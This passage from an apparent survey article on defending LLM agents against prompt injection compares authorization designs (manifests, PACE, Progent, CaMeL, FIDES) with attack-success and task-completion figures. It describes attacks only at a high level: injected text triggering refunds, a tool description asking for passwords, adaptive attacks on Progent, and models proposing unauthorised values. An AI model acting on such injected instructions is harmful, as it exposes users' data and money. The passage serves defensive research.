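| Each field | May this value fill this slot? | The order number comes from the employee, the amount from the payment record |
| The effect | What exactly will the tool do? | Pay 60 euros to the card that paid for order 4417 |
| The call | May it happen now, and how often? | One refund for this order |

The host program writes the action into a *manifest*, a record that ties all three to one exact call. It then uses up the permission for that call and runs the tool. If a false report of failure leads the model to propose the same refund again, the host program refuses because no permission is left.

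Untrusted text can fill a field only through a *typed release*, in which trusted code checks a narrow value and approves it for that field alone. For a coding agent, an error log may supply the path of the file to repair, but it can't determine which tool the agent uses or mark the repair as approved. The agent may also quote the log in a comment, but any program that later acts on the comment has to treat it as untrusted.

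An edit to a code repository has to draw on untrusted text, such as a bug report, so its effect needs to be authorized. The host program works out which files would change and how, and trusted code approves or rejects that exact change. If anything differs when the tool runs, such as the path or the starting version, the host program refuses to make the edit. A check like this would address the flaw in Copilot Chat, where one piece of code approved a path and another wrote to a different one.

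Santos-Grueiro tested the system in 400 repository episodes. No action ran without the required authority, and the agent completed the task safely in 231 episodes (58%). In 73 others the software couldn't parse the model's output, in 61 the edit wasn't authorised, and in 35 an authorised edit ran but didn't solve the task.

The count of zero shows that the mechanism worked as designed on these tasks, blocking actions that its policy didn't authorise. The count would still be zero if the policy had wrongly approved a harmful edit. The evidence for the mechanism itself is also limited, because only 266 episodes got as far as an authorised action, and zero failures in 266 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%.

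In a separate test, models with public weights proposed an unauthorised value in 196 of 300 cases. A prompt that explained the rules reduced this to 67. The host program let none of the proposals run, with or without that prompt.

### PACE: a decision just before the tool runs

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why reviewing a mail tool from a marketplace may not remove the need for later checks. Two tools can have identical code that sends whatever text the model supplies, and differ only in their written instructions. One tool's instructions tell the model to use a fixed template, and the other's tell it to include a password. If the reviewer's evidence looks the same for both, the reviewer can't safely exempt either from later checks.

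PACE therefore checks each call just before it runs. One part checks whether protected data or untrusted text has a recorded path to a harmful effect and, if so, finds the least burdensome way to cut that path. The other part compares the call's effects with what the user's authenticated request permits.

On eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. It reduced task completion by at most three percentage points, far less than CaMeL did in the banking test. Most of the security came from the comparison with the user's request. A small search for attacks that adapt to PACE succeeded against none of 30 targets, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%.

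Li and colleagues prove their guarantees for a strict version of PACE but test a looser one, which can restore a call that the path check blocked and can repair a call without checking the result again. The full proof therefore doesn't cover the version whose low overhead they measured.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from tests on fixed sets of attacks, as did the good results for earlier defences. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for twelve defences that used training or filtering to help a model resist injections. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but when attackers adapted to them, most failed more than 90% of the time.

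Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent to find out whether defences outside the model resist attacks better. Progent compares every tool call with a list of permitted calls. Ordinary code makes the comparison, but a language model writes the list and can extend it during the task. The researchers aimed their adaptive attack at that model. They compared CaMeL and FIDES only on paper, so their experiment provides no evidence about how well those two would resist attacks.

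The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The researchers used the first eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings and ran everything three times:

| Measure | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
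| Attack success, mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent kept the success rates of both attacks low. The small model ignored the workspace injections even without a defence, so that row can't be used to measure Progent's effect. With that row excluded, Progent reduced the mean attack success rate from 38.7% to 6.4%, and the adaptive attack reached 4.0%.

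The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which may mean only that it was a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the changes meant to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to obey the attacker's instructions. They tested one attack design on one weak model and didn't test attacks that use only permitted calls. Their results are not peer-reviewed, and their employer, LaunchSafe, is building its own security tools on the same approach. Progent's researchers had reported similar rates for adaptive attacks on GPT-4o, between about 0.5% and 4.2%.

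The agent's ordinary work suffered more than its security. In Slack, it completed 47.5% of its tasks without Progent and 20.8% with it.

### What the designs cost

The figures in the table come from different models and tasks, so they show the kind of cost and not a ranking.

| Design | Completed tasks | Computation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 77% under attack, against 84% undefended | About 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens | Narisetty and colleagues, from CaMeL's paper |
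| CaMeL, banking only | 38% with checks, 67% to 71% without | Not given | Garby and colleagues |
| FIDES | 6.3% lower than a basic agent, with checks off in both | Not given | Costa and colleagues |
| Progent | 27.1% under attack, against 45.2% undefended | About 15 times as many model calls | Narisetty and colleagues |
| Context-to-Execution Integrity | 58% of repository episodes, with no undefended figure | 9 to 15 seconds per request with hosted models | Santos-Grueiro |

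CaMeL's quarantined model only extracts information, so it can be smaller than the privileged model. Willison points out that it could run on the user's own machine, which would keep private emails away from the company that supplies the larger model.

These designs block some tasks on purpose. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by eleven researchers who write that their patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Narisetty and colleagues consider the deepest open problem to be cases in which outside text is supposed to cause an action, such as adding a meeting to a calendar when an email asks for one. Systems usually handle these cases by asking the user for approval.

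Someone also has to write the policies. Santos-Grueiro's policies covered 24 sinks with 149 fields and needed 141 tests of the code that checks values. A first audit found 18 problems, including approvals that relied on ordinary prose and slots that accepted too much. Santos-Grueiro also designed the system, and a shop's developers would probably make more mistakes. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, writes that he has trouble thinking through such policies.

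A missing label can be as harmful as a wrong policy. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. If the shop's developers add a field for sellers' comments and forget to label it, the agent will trust those comments as if the shop had written them. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but every forgotten label would then block legitimate work until somebody noticed the omission.

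There is little evidence from production use. Narisetty and colleagues consider adding a system like Progent to an existing agent a solved problem, at least in prototypes, because it can sit between the agent and its tools. CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the agent or replace the part that plans. The reported results come from benchmarks and simulated tools, and Santos-Grueiro states that the experiments touched no real accounts, payments or production services. A benchmark also has a fixed set of tools and tasks, whereas a business adds new ones and has to keep its policies up to date. Narisetty and colleagues report that policies were already hard to assign in AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, and that defences sometimes blocked legitimate work there.
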